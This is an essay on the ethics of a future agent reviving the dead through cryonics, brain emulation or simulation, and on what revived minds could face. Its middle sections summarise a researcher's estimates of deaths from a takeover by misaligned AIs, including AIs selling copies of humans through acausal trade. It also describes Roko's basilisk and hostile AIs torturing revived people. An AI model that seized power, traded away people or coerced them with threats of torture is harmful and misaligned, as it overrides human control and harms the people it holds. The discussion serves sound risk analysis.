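# The ethics of a powerful future agent reviving the dead

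## What would it mean to bring back the dead?

Technological resurrection is the return of a dead person to conscious life by technical means. Nobody can do it yet. Some people pay to have their bodies or brains stored, hoping that a later society, or a machine far more intelligent than any human, will learn how. Others collect records of their lives so that a future computer can rebuild their minds. Most writing on the subject is about whether any of this could work. The ethical questions concern the agent that succeeds, the *reviver*, which might be an AI, a state, a company or a whole society. The *revived mind* is the conscious being that results, whether in a body or running on a computer.

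Suppose a woman dies of cancer in 2026. She has signed up for *cryonics*, the storage of a legally dead person's body or brain at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. A team cools her body, replaces her blood with an antifreeze solution and lowers her into liquid nitrogen. She wakes three centuries later. The company that stored her and everyone she knew are gone. She cannot tell who woke her or why, whether the body she feels is real, or whether the same agent has woken her before. The agent may want to make her well, as a doctor would, but it may also want something else from her.

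### Three routes to revival

The most conservative route is to repair the preserved brain itself. In *Revival of Alcor Patients* (2018), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposes a way to do this for clients of Alcor, the largest cryonics organisation. In his plan, robots about two microns across enter the body while it is still at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They tunnel along the blood vessels, which brings them within about 20 microns of every point in the brain, and examine the tissue region by region. Where the antifreeze protected the tissue, it can be warmed until it is liquid, and repairs continue in that state. Where ice or cracks did serious damage, the robots record the position of every molecule, computers outside the body infer the region's original structure, and the robots rebuild it while it is still cold.

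If the damage is so bad that the robots cannot find the vessels, Merkle's fallback is to scan the entire brain atom by atom, correct the errors in the data and build a new brain to the corrected plan. The scan he finds easiest to envisage destroys the brain as it goes. Fine probes sit 100 nanometres apart, and each covers a square of 100 by 100 nanometres at a resolution of 0.1 nanometre, which makes a million points. At ten million points a second, one pass takes a tenth of a second. If each pass takes the probes one nanometre deeper, they advance roughly a millimetre a day and get through a brain 100 millimetres thick in about 100 days. To store the data, Merkle allowed 100 bits for every atom in the brain and ten atoms for every bit in an earlier article for the magazine *Cryonics* (1994). That comes to a memory about a thousand times the volume of the brain, or somewhat over a cubic metre.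 These figures show at most that physics permits the procedure, and nobody has built any of the machines.

A reviver could also use the same scan to build an *emulation*, a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain, without making new tissue. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) divides the work into recording the activity of brains, mapping their structure, and running the resulting model in a real or virtual body. All three have advanced considerably since 2008, but no method yet records more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously while distinguishing each neuron and each impulse.

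Fruit fly research shows how far scientists can get in simulating a brain from its wiring map alone. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring map of the whole brain of an adult fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts between nerve cells. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, uses an earlier model of the fly brain to separate what was measured from what was assumed. That model took from the map only which neurons connect and at how many points. Its builders gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constant, because nobody can measure these in each cell. The model still predicted how a signal travels from the neurons that taste sugar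 to the one that extends the proboscis. Experiments on living flies confirmed some of its predictions and refuted others.

For revival, what a wiring map leaves out matters more than the fly behaviour it can reproduce, because all flies extend the proboscis towards sugar. The map does not record how strong each contact is or how learning has changed it, and that is where one would look for whatever makes a brain a particular individual's. The cost of mapping is falling fast, however. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping the mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the people behind the emulation report, now estimates about five years and $100 million, and considers a human emulation plausible within a few decades.

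Repair and emulation both need a brain, and nearly everyone who has ever died has left none. Only records of them remain, such as letters, photographs, DNA and other people's memories. Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, describes several ways a superintelligent AI might rebuild a mind from these traces. It could take a general model of a human mind, implant memories and adjust it until its behaviour matches the record, though Turchin expects the result to resemble a very advanced chatbot. It could use what the person wrote to predict what she would have written next, much as language models do. Or it could simulate her whole life, starting from her DNA and the circumstances of her childhood, and correct the simulation wherever it departs from known facts.

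Turchin proposes doing this for everybody at once. His *resurrection simulation* would simulate past human lives to recreate the minds of the people who lived them. It would work as follows.

1. The AI collects all available data about the past, including archives, video, brain scans and whatever very fine archaeology can recover.
2. It starts a simulated human history from known initial conditions and steers it towards known results. Homer must write the *Iliad*.
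3. Whenever someone in the simulation dies, it records the state of that person's mind.
4. Throughout, it skips moments of unbearable suffering and computes only their after-effects. Turchin puts the threshold high, at something like death by fire.
5. At the end of the run it holds approximate models of most people who ever lived, as they were when they died.
6. It moves these minds into another simulation, an afterlife that may look like the one their religion promised. There it explains the real state of affairs to them slowly and enlarges their abilities.

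Turchin argues that reviving everyone together would take less computation per person, because the AI cannot simulate one life without simulating parts of hundreds or thousands of others. Each fact about the past also limits what many minds could have contained. For example, if a town had a tower, everyone in the town knew about it.

The weak point is lost information. Nobody will ever know whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father, and a simulation can fit all the surviving evidence and still give him the wrong memory. People who left almost no trace would appear as extras or as random inventions. To get round this, Turchin borrows an idea from a writer named Almond, who imagined filling a lost brain file with the output of a quantum random generator. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, the right mind turns up in one of them. Turchin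 admits that most minds made this way would be garbage or damaged near-copies, likely to suffer. He would therefore start with a working model of a human mind and randomize only what the records do not settle, with AIs in different branches producing different versions. Even if the physics is right, nobody in any one branch could tell whether they had produced the right mind.

### When a person is beyond recovery

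Doctors have had to redefine death several times as their methods improved, and the ordinary medical definition is close to circular: resuscitation is futile because the patient is dead, and the patient is dead because resuscitation is futile. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov trace a definition that does not depend on the state of medicine to Merkle. *Information-theoretic death* is the point after which no technology, however advanced, could recover the brain structures that encode a person. The woman in the nitrogen is legally dead, but whether she is dead in this stricter sense depends on how much of those structures the cold has preserved.

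The idea presupposes that memory and character lie in lasting brain structure and do not depend on continuous brain activity. There is good evidence for this. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) points to heart and vessel surgery under deep cooling, in which the brain's electrical activity stops completely and patients wake with their memories and personality largely unchanged. Nematode worms (*C. elegans*) that had learned a behaviour before cryopreservation also still showed it afterwards. However, *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by one of the original experimenters, notes that no independent group has repeated the work and that the animal has only about 300 neurons.

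It is much less clear how soon after the heart stops the information is lost. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze*, a history of cryonics told by one of its researchers, describes experiments on cats from the 1980s. When Alcor's staff began the procedure immediately after death, the antifreeze spread perfectly through the brain. When they waited 30 minutes, the electron microscope showed extensive damage at the synapses. Merkle is hopeful about such damage because a brain holds a good deal of redundant information, so a powerful enough computer could infer the original from what remains, until at some level of noise the data become ambiguous. Song thinks that cryonics organisations have relied too heavily on this hope, and that a brain whose fine structure is gone cannot be revived even in theory. Merkle and Song accept the same definition but disagree about how many of the people now in storage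 are beyond revival by it.

### From Fedorov to 2026

The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who regarded resurrection as a duty of the living, proposed in a 1903 work to collect the scattered atoms of the dead. The modern movement began with Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan. Biologists had been freezing and reviving sperm cells since 1949, and in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) Ettinger argued that doing the same with organs and whole bodies was largely a matter of scale. Until methods improved, he thought it well worth freezing people imperfectly and betting that future machines could repair the damage. He expected the practice to become standard within about five years.

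The first person to be cryonically preserved was James Bedford, a psychology professor, on 12 January 1967. His is the earliest entry in Cryonics Archive's *Complete List of Non-Confidential Cryopreserved Alcor Patients*. The Cryonics Society of California, which treated him, relied on relatives to keep paying for refrigeration. Most stopped paying after a year or two, and the society folded. Its other clients thawed, but Bedford is still in storage. Later organisations take the money in advance and pay for the cooling out of the interest.

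In October 2026 Igor Artyukhov, science director of the Russian company KrioRus, said that 740 people were in cryonic storage worldwide, 566 of them in the United States and 109 in Russia, according to Вести.ru's *Россия — вторая в мире по количеству криосохраненных тел после США*. Nobody has revived any of them, or any complex animal that has gone through the full procedure. The best result so far is in small pieces of brain. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) cooled slices of mouse hippocampus, a region essential to memory, into a glassy state without ice crystals, kept them that way for up to a week, and rewarmed them. The cells consumed oxygen and passed signals, and their synapses could still undergo the lasting strengthening that neuroscientists associate with learning. Some responses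 were weaker than in fresh tissue, and the experiment did not test whether any memory had survived.

Since no one can run the real test, researchers have asked experts instead. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, 33 from a list of specialists in the physical traces of memory and the rest from the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. The survey described a laboratory animal's brain after successful *aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation*, Song's method, which chemically fixes the proteins in place before the antifreeze and the cold. The median respondent gave a 41 percent chance that such a brain holds enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, though answers clustered around 10 percent and around 75 percent. For an emulation that reproduces the animal's memory behaviour,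 the median was 40 percent, rising to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded from that animal's brain cells beforehand. The median respondent thought a human emulation as likely as not by about 2125. Response rates were low, at 12 percent for the specialists and 7 percent for the others.

The same team then surveyed 334 American doctors for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). They asked the doctors to imagine an elderly patient whose preservation began within minutes of cardiac arrest and whose biopsies showed the brain intact down to the synapses. The doctors' median estimate was a 25.5 percent probability that much of the information behind her memory and personality remained, so that revival might be technically possible, even if only in the distant future. When asked more generally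 about revival after preservation, 28 percent of the doctors found it plausible and 47 percent found it implausible.

Both surveys assume an excellent preservation, so their numbers are not the odds of waking up, though people sometimes quote them that way. Real preservations are often poor, partly because the law requires a team to wait until the heart has stopped. The estimates also leave out whether the storage will last, whether anyone will build the machines and whether anyone will want to use them. All three authors work in cryonics, as Gizmodo pointed out, which is a reason to look hard at the ideal cases they chose, though a median of one in four is too low to do much to promote cryonics.

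### Is it the same person?

Even if everything works and a mind wakes with the woman's memories, habits and name, it is still an open question whether she has come back.

One answer is based on *psychological continuity*. A later person is the same as an earlier one if her memories, character and intentions carry on closely enough from the earlier person's, whatever she is made of. On this account, a faithful emulation is the woman just as much as a repaired body would be. Turchin holds a strong form of the view. By his test, the revived mind is the same person as the original if it could not discover from its own experience that it was a copy, even when able to compare itself with the original.

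Continuity comes in degrees, so someone revived from a damaged brain may be only partly continuous with the person who died. Hughes, in *The Future of Death*, expects that the law will one day set a threshold, and that people revived with too little of their old psychology may count as new persons. Ettinger had earlier thought that identity was man-made and better described in degrees, measured by whatever standard suits the purpose.

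The opposing answer is that a copy is someone else. On this view, the woman died in 2026, however exact the emulation, and the mind that wakes is a new person who wrongly believes that she signed the papers. Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish between informational identity, which measures how alike two minds are, and observer identity, which concerns whether my exact copy will be me. Anyone who denies that the copy will be me must suppose that the original has something the information leaves out, such as a soul or an unbroken stream of consciousness. Turchin and Chernyakov object that nobody can measure such a thing, so for now its existence is only a belief.

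There is a good argument for the view, however. If the reviver runs the woman's scan on two computers, two minds wake, each with her memories, and within a minute they are thinking different thoughts. They are plainly two different people, so they cannot both be her, and neither has a better claim to be her than the other. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit responded to this kind of case by giving up the assumption that identity is what matters. He thought the woman had reason to care about someone carrying on her psychology, and now two people do. Many readers find that hard to believe about their own survival.

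The claim that the revived person is the one who died is stronger for some routes to revival than for others. Light repair keeps most of the original brain, and it resembles the cooled surgery from which patients already wake after all brain activity has stopped. Few people think those patients wake as someone else, although anyone who believes identity requires an unbroken stream of consciousness may have to. For an emulation or a brain rebuilt from a scan, the claim depends much more on the psychological view of identity. For a mind from a resurrection simulation, it depends on that view and also on accepting some invented memories.

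Much of the moral argument depends on which answer is right, though the revived person can be hurt either way. If the revived mind is the woman who died, reviving her can benefit her, keep or break a promise to her, or go against her wishes. If it is a new person, the dead woman's consent was on behalf of somebody else, and revival gave her nothing. The reviver has then created a person who would not otherwise have existed, which raises the *non-identity problem*, the difficulty of saying how an act wrongs someone who would not exist without it and whose life is worth living.

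### What the reviver decides

The woman stored in liquid nitrogen cannot wake herself or ask anyone else to do it, so the reviver decides whether she wakes. Turchin and Chernyakov count later generations' interest in the dead among the necessary conditions of any revival. The reviver also decides when to wake her, and the state of the tissue doesn't force a decision this year or this century. Song estimates that chemical reactions that take one second at body temperature take 48 days in liquid nitrogen, so three centuries of storage amount to less than forty minutes at body temperature.

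The reviver also chooses her form. It could repair her body, give her a new one or run her as a program, make one copy of her or thousands, and restore all of her memories or only some. It also decides, among other things, where she wakes, who else is there, what she learns about her situation and whether she can leave it.

A surgeon operating on an unconscious patient has some of the power a reviver would have, but the patient has relatives nearby, and colleagues and courts can hold the surgeon accountable. Parents decide whether and when to have a child, but they do not choose its memories, and the child grows up among other people who may take its side. A woman revived after three hundred years would have such protection only if the reviver, or another agent able to restrain the reviver, chose to provide it.

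## Why would a powerful agent revive anyone, and would it treat them well?

The revived woman's safety depends largely on what the reviver wants from her. Turchin and Chernyakov list four kinds of reviver. A friendly superintelligence revives everyone because it considers that good. Another AI revives people as a means to something else. Relatives want their dead back. The woman also has an interest in the outcome, and can set conditions for her revival in advance. Other possible motives are a contract to revive her, research into the past, labour, trade and punishment.

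How well a revived person fares depends on whether the reviver can get what it wants while she is miserable. A doctor who wants a healthy patient can't, but a historian who wants to know how people talked in 2026 perhaps can.

### Revivers who want her back

A friendly superintelligence has the safest motive for reviving a dead person, because her wellbeing is part of its aim. However, it would act on its own understanding of the good, which may differ from hers. Turchin and Chernyakov also point out an oddity in any well-meant revival. The reviver gathers a great many small facts to recreate the same person, but should then start changing her, since many of her old traits will be useless or harmful in the new world. It would be simpler to wake her already improved. A reviver that cared a great deal about wellbeing and little about identity might change her so much that the person who benefits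 is hardly the one who died.

A benevolent AI might still leave a cryonics patient frozen. Turchin and Chernyakov note that some utilitarians think it would do more good to create new people who are better adapted to life and less prone to suffering. To revive the patient, the AI would have to care about people who have already lived, and not only about how much happiness there is.

Relatives want a particular dead person back, and most of them would want her to be happy. Turchin and Chernyakov think some relatives' wishes are more self-centred than others. A bereaved lover may miss her so badly that he prefers a quick, partial revival to a slow, complete one, and he may care more about how she behaves than about whether she is the same person. At the extreme, he only wants a new girlfriend who resembles the old one. Turchin gives the example of Bob, who wants his dead friend John Smith back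 but remembers only the first letter of the surname. Bob would accept any John S., but John wants to be John Smith. A woman revived for such a lover at least has somebody who is fond of her, but he needs her company and would lose it if she recovered fully and decided to live elsewhere.

When a person has been in cryonic storage for three centuries, her relatives may be dead too. Readers discussed this problem under *Cryonics wants to be small, or why should the future want you?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. One suggested that somebody could revive a person who knew her, and that person could then revive her. This works better when more people are in storage.

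A reviver might also act because a contract requires it. Merkle describes Alcor's mission as keeping its present patients in storage, storing its future ones, and eventually restoring all of them to health and reintegrating them into society. He admits that the organisation has historically ignored the last part. A reviver under contract will probably do the job as cheaply as the terms allow, so the wording matters. A promise to restore patients to health and reintegrate them requires much more than waking them up. A company that is still looking for customers has a further reason to do the job well, because contented revived clients would help it attract new ones. That reason would weaken in a society that had largely conquered death, because few people would need to buy storage.

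A dead woman's own wishes fit her interests best. Turchin and Chernyakov expect her to care most about remaining herself and less about her exact traits, apart from those she values. But her wishes have an effect only if another agent decides to act on them, out of affection or duty or because of a contract.

### Revivers who want something from her

Turchin and Chernyakov give the example of an AI that revives people as a means to a perfect simulation of its own past. If a woman was lonely in 2019, the simulation would have to include her loneliness, and making her happier would make it less accurate. Turchin's resurrection simulation leaves out unbearable suffering for the sake of the people inside, but an AI interested only in accuracy would not have that reason to leave it out.

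Researchers might want to revive a dead person because she would probably offer a rare opportunity to learn valuable things about the past. But intelligent beings are sometimes willing to harm others when it is expedient. In *Cryonics: Traps and Transformations* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Story imagines future humans or a superintelligent AI keeping a revived person alive for agonizing research, without remorse.

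Research would not necessarily hurt the revived person. A comfortable, willing witness would probably give better testimony than a frightened one. But an advanced reviver could read many of her memories from a scan without waking her. If it does wake her, it presumably wants to learn something it cannot easily get from the scan, such as how a person of her time behaves, and that might include how she behaves when afraid or in pain. Once the researchers have their answers, they also need some other reason to keep her alive and well.

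If an agent revives someone for her work, her contentment matters to it as far as it affects that work. An agent that can alter her mind or restart it has less need to keep her content than a human employer does. An agent able to repair a brain molecule by molecule should also be able to build better workers, so it is hard to see why it would choose the dead for forced labour, a common fear in discussions of revival. Labour is a more plausible motive if emulation becomes cheap before machines can do most jobs, or if the job requires an authentic person from the past.

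In another of Story's cases, a technology company owns a virtual world and profits from the people who live there as programs. The woman finds life there unbearably tedious, but the company prevents residents from ending their lives because it would lose money. The company gains nothing from her misery, but as long as it profits from her presence, it has no reason to ask whether she is happy.

### Copies kept for sale

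A powerful agent might also revive the woman because somebody else would give it something in return. The most detailed discussion of this motive, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, concerns people who are alive when AIs take over the world. Greenblatt supposes that misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those their makers intended, have seized effectively all power, and asks how many people would die. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He guesses that about half of all living people would die in expectation, with a 25 percent chance of human extinction.

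Greenblatt thinks that AIs with no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably by expanding their industry until they had boiled the oceans or taken the planet apart. But a very slight motive to spare people would be enough, because doing so would take so few resources. Moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and keeping them only as emulations might take about a trillionth. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs have such a motive, and a 20 percent chance that it would not be enough if they did, for example because several AIs are racing each other and none can risk the delay. Together, this gives about a 70 percent chance that a slight motive exists and saves people.

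He then allows for AIs that care a good deal about people, or that do not want to expand quickly, and arrives at a 15 percent chance of extinction through industrial expansion. Killing during the takeover adds about 5 percentage points, and AIs that want people dead, or want to do something equally bad to them, add about 4, for a total of roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds another 26 points and brings the expected deaths to about half of all people.

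The slight motive could come from the AIs' own kindness or from trade. When a reader asked, Greenblatt put about 60 percent of the weight on trade. The trading partners might be aliens that the AIs meet as they spread through space. They might also be agents that the AIs never meet, through *acausal trade*, in which two agents that cannot communicate each do something the other wants because each can work out that the other would reason in the same way. For example, a distant civilization that cares about humans might use some of its resources for what the AIs want, expecting AIs like these to spare their humans in return. The AIs would have to be able to reason about such partners and care about the result. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that they could do so before their expansion had killed anyone.

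Under this motive, how the AIs treat the woman depends on what the buyer is paying for. If the buyer respects her wishes, they have to keep her in a state she would accept. Greenblatt expects such respect to be fairly common and would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for people as death. Several readers disagreed. One argued that some buyers would want a pristine copy in storage, and others a pleasant zoo designed around their own interests. Storage also suits the seller, because an AI that doesn't yet know who the buyers are, or whether they exist, can later offer a stored copy to almost any of them, including one who wants the original solar system rebuilt around her. Another reader suspected that a cheap imitation would satisfy a desire for humans, as a plush toy can satisfy a desire for a pet.

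Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, replied to Greenblatt on Twitter. He thought that any weak preference an AI had about humans would probably come out distorted, and that the people who now exist would be unlikely to satisfy it best. He found the sale of backups to aliens too specific a story to deserve a probability above 50 percent, and he expected most versions of it to include a step that most people would call death. A buyer might not run a person until billions of years later, in an alien zoo, or might distort the mind before restoring it, and the AI might sell the same person several times. Soares considered this exotic and close enough to death that a warning about AI need not mention it, though he was willing to acknowledge the possibility.

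Greenblatt and Soares agree that humanity would lose control of its future, and part of their dispute is about the word "death". Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI emulates them against their will and they would still object on reflection, or if it stores them and never runs them. But every case Soares lists ends with someone conscious and under a buyer's control. A warning about AI may reasonably count these cases as death, but a person in the alien zoo has been revived, and how the buyer treats her matters as much as it would for anyone else. Greenblatt also thinks that running a stored person takes so few resources that any motive to do it would be enough.

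He later became somewhat more pessimistic. He now gives a 35 percent chance that the AIs' own kindness would lead them to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gives a 75 percent chance that trade would, provided that the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25 percent to about 35 percent.

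These figures do not apply directly to people already in cryonic storage. The AIs would have to keep the tanks cold throughout their own expansion and then make repairs that living people do not need. A buyer who wanted only some humans could get living ones. The preserved dead would be worth the extra effort mainly to a buyer who wanted everyone who could still be saved, and that seems like one of the kinder buyers.

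### Threats and punishments

If some agents care about people, other agents can threaten them by hurting those people. Greenblatt says an AI might do this for itself or be paid to do it for someone else, and he expects the results to be worse than death. He also finds it unclear why anyone would bother doing this to such a powerless group, and he considers all active motives to harm people unlikely. A reviver that makes threats needs the other side to believe the suffering is real. The revived person's happiness is useful to it only as something to offer in return for payment.

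*Roko's basilisk* is a threat aimed at the revived people themselves. In the scenario, which a LessWrong user called Roko proposed in 2010, a future superintelligence will do so much good that each year of delay in building it means more deaths. It would therefore want people in the past to have worked harder on building it, and it could recreate and torture those who had understood this and had not helped. If people today foresee that, they have a reason to help now, so the AI seems to have a reason to be the kind of agent that would carry out the threat. The threat can influence only people who have heard of it, which is why readers named it after a monster that kills whoever looks at it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which did much to make it famous.

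The standard objection is that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. By the time it can punish anyone, people have either helped or not, and torturing them would use computing power without changing that. Defenders of the argument turn to decision theories on which an agent should follow the policy that it would have been best for others to predict. People who keep their promises even when they no longer benefit do something similar, and others trust them for it. However, this works only if the prediction depends on what the agent will do. People can often tell whether a friend is reliable, but nobody in 2026 can examine the decisions of an AI that does not exist. People frightened by the argument will be just as frightened whether or not the AI eventually punishes anyone, so it has no reason to punish them. It also has no reason to threaten people who ignore such threats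 on principle.

A further problem is that the argument singles out one AI among many possible ones. A different AI might punish the people who helped build its rival. Story dismisses a similar fear, that we live in a simulation whose makers will punish cryonics users with billions of years of agony, because no available evidence supports it.

A reviver might also want retribution for its own sake, which does not depend on any of this reasoning. People often want wrongdoers to suffer even when it will deter nobody, and moral standards change. If a slaveholder could be revived, some people today would want to see him punished. A later society might feel the same about the woman in the nitrogen for something that was ordinary in her time, such as eating meat. Such a reviver would need her to suffer and, unlike Bob, would need her to be the person who actually did it. I know of no way to put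 a probability on this, but it requires only a society with strong moral feelings and little mercy, and there have been many of those.

### Would a society able to revive the dead be kind?

Supporters of cryonics often argue that a society's ability to revive people is a good sign about that society. Revival would require advanced technology, and poor societies would not spend money on it. Wealth, on this view, tends to bring moral progress in time. Supporters also point out that if war, collapse or extinction occurs, the tanks will thaw and nobody will be revived. They conclude that anyone who is revived can infer that things have gone fairly well.

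The inference rules out many bad futures, but not a rich society that is cruel, or one that is decent to its own members and indifferent to the people it revives. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery only in 1962, after more than two decades of exporting oil. Supporters can reply that culture does change, only more slowly than an economy grows. But if AI produces the technology for revival within a few years, moral attitudes will have had little time to change.

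Story accepts that a technologically advanced society might well be too morally advanced to revive people into terrible lives, but says nobody can be certain of this. He adds that good intentions are not enough, because a virtual world might forbid suicide for reasons that are sound for nearly all its residents, and the rule could still trap someone revived from the distant past, who would probably be very unlike them. He refers to Thau (2020) for further replies, which he considers more ingenious. Thau examines the case for governments to promote cryonics. That case assumes that a policy with a chance of benefiting people is good if it violates no moral constraint and does not cause too much harm. A government that relied on this reasoning would need some idea of how revivers would probably behave.

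The later treatment of Egyptian mummies is a partial precedent. *How to live forever* (2015), a sceptical blog post, recalls that later peoples ground them up for patent medicines or propped them up in museums. The Egyptians had preserved their dead for another life, but richer and more technically advanced societies felt no duty to respect that. However, nobody who took the medicines thought the mummies could be revived. The precedent shows how people treat remains, and a society that could revive the dead might regard them as patients.

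Indifference is a more likely attitude than cruelty. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) raises the possibility that future people will have no interest in reviving strangers who are profoundly different from them. On this argument, an indifferent agent would usually leave the dead as they are, which makes them no worse off, and the agents that do revive people would mostly be those that care about them.

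*Cryonics wants to be small* describes a case in which scientists find a few frozen *Homo habilis*, early relatives of humans, and can revive them. The scientists would probably do so and keep them in a comfortable zoo, with plenty of food and no predators. If they found millions, they would revive a few dozen for study and leave the rest. An agent that does not care about the dead for their own sake can still find a few of them valuable. One reader objected that a revived *Homo habilis* would be closer to a person with a developmental disability than to an ape, and that states spend large sums on helping such people. Another wondered whether revived people would become an underclass. The zoo example shows that a reviver can meet people's bodily needs generously without giving them any say in their lives.

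The numbers in this example are somewhat reassuring. A reviver that wants specimens takes a few dozen, while one that cares about the dead wants all of them. If both kinds were equally common, most revived people would be revived by one that cares about them. But only about 740 people are in storage now, so a few dozen would be a noticeable share. A reviver that has scanned one person can also run her thousands of times, so even a few specimens could result in a large number of minds.

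Another reassuring argument is that an AI in need of human brains would find living ones easier to use, because preserved ones need repair. This is a good reply to the fear that preserved people are in special danger during an AI takeover, when there would be billions of living people to choose from. The argument is weaker if the living have died out or changed beyond recognition by the time the AI takes an interest, and it fails if the reviver wants somebody from a particular century.

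While revival is expensive, the reviver needs a strong motive, such as love, duty or a large profit. Once it is cheap, idle curiosity is enough, and people who could never have funded a research programme can wake someone for amusement. Slight kindness is also enough, as in Greenblatt's argument about sparing the living. There are then more revivers of every sort, and the woman's prospects depend on whether the kind ones can stop the others.

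### Forecasts about digital minds

No one has surveyed experts about how revivers would behave, but for *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people about digital minds in February and March 2025. Participants included digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. A *digital mind* here is any computer system capable of subjective experience, which would include a conscious emulation of a dead person. The median estimates were a 90 percent probability that such minds are possible in principle, 50 percent that someone will have created one by 2050, and 65 percent by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience, but expected machine-learning systems to come first.

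Participants widely expected companies to make most digital minds in the first decade, ahead of governments and universities. They disagreed about whether the minds' lives would be good or bad on balance, but leaned slightly towards good. Optimists pointed out that makers could design minds for wellbeing and that the minds might be able to modify themselves. Pessimists expected makers to neglect the minds' welfare, mistreat them or cause suffering during training. Most participants thought the public would greatly underestimate how well or badly a digital mind's life can go. They expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm within ten years of the first digital mind, and limited support for full civil rights.

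The population of digital minds could also grow quickly. The median estimate was that within five years of the first digital mind, all of them together would have as much capacity for wellbeing and suffering as a billion humans. Someone revived as an emulation at that point would share her legal status with a huge and recent population of digital minds, and people would still be arguing about what those minds were owed.

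For the questions about society, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, so the answers apply only indirectly to revived people. An emulation with a name, a family and a human past might attract more sympathy than other software. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. Even so, these participants, who have thought about the subject more than most people, do not assume that the makers of digital minds will treat those minds well.

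If the reviver is an AI, human moral progress protects the woman only as far as people have managed to give the AI decent goals. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's current models was low, but found the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

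### Could kind revivers outnumber cruel ones?

Turchin accepts that a hostile AI might revive people in order to torture them, and proposes that benevolent AIs could rescue the victims by making many copies of them. Suppose a hostile AI is torturing the woman. A benevolent AI elsewhere makes 999 copies of her current mind and gives each a next moment without pain. None of the thousand can tell which one she is. If what matters in survival is that her mental states continue, no matter which computer runs them, then each should think there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the torture is about to stop. Turchin thinks benevolent AIs could rescue her almost at once by doing this for every moment of her experience.

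He suggests weighting each simulated mind by the energy used to compute it, rather than just counting copies. The AIs with the most resources would then determine where a revived mind is most likely to find itself, and benevolent ones could use their share to ensure that most of the dead find themselves in good simulations.

If a copy of the woman is a different person, the benevolent AI has created 999 people with terrible memories and done nothing for her. Even if the copies are her, one mind is still being tortured in the hostile AI's simulation while the 999 others recover. Anyone who judges the outcome by how much suffering it contains will see no improvement in that simulation, though they may value the new lives. Turchin concedes that the idea is controversial and needs fixing so that it does not cause more suffering than it relieves.

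The benevolent AI would also have to know the victim's exact state of mind, or produce so many variants that some match it, and it may have no contact with the hostile AI. The hostile AI can make more copies too, so the outcome depends on which side has more resources. Turchin assumes that the benevolent side does, but gives no independent evidence. The assumption has some support, because someone who wants to save all the dead has a reason to run far more minds than someone who wants a few of them for research or sale. But a reviver who wants to cause as much suffering as possible would also have a reason to run large numbers of minds. If a benevolent AI can reach the hostile one and stop it, that would help the victim on any view of identity.

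## What could be done to a revived mind?

A reviver that runs a dead woman as an emulation could copy her, return her to an earlier state, delete her wish to leave, or restore her if she escaped or died. A slaveholder could beat, sell or kill the people he held, but he could do none of these things. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) quotes Anders Sandberg, a pioneer of the ethics of emulation, who says that anybody with access to the computer can erase or alter an emulation's mental states, and can copy the emulation without its noticing. Chomanski also quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who compare the manager of a simulated world to a god. The manager could adjust the inhabitants' psychology, cause disasters, bring back the dead, or change the past by returning to a saved point. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel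 and Garza conclude that people would probably owe human-grade artificial minds more than they owe human strangers.

Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs for a good life, only he can supply it, and he is free to refuse. She is less vulnerable if there are other suppliers, if she needs the thing less, or if rules limit his freedom to refuse. An emulation needs computing power to exist, and at first she can get it only from the reviver. Chomanski distinguishes her situation from that of adults in love or airline passengers who depend on a pilot, because they choose to be vulnerable and people can generally survive without a particular friend. He finds small children a closer comparison, except that an emulation has an adult's mind and her dependence may never end.

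A repaired body would give the woman some protection, since it runs at only one speed and is harder to copy than a file. But an agent that can repair a brain molecule by molecule can also rewrite it that way, and may well keep the scan.

### Failed revivals and relived lives

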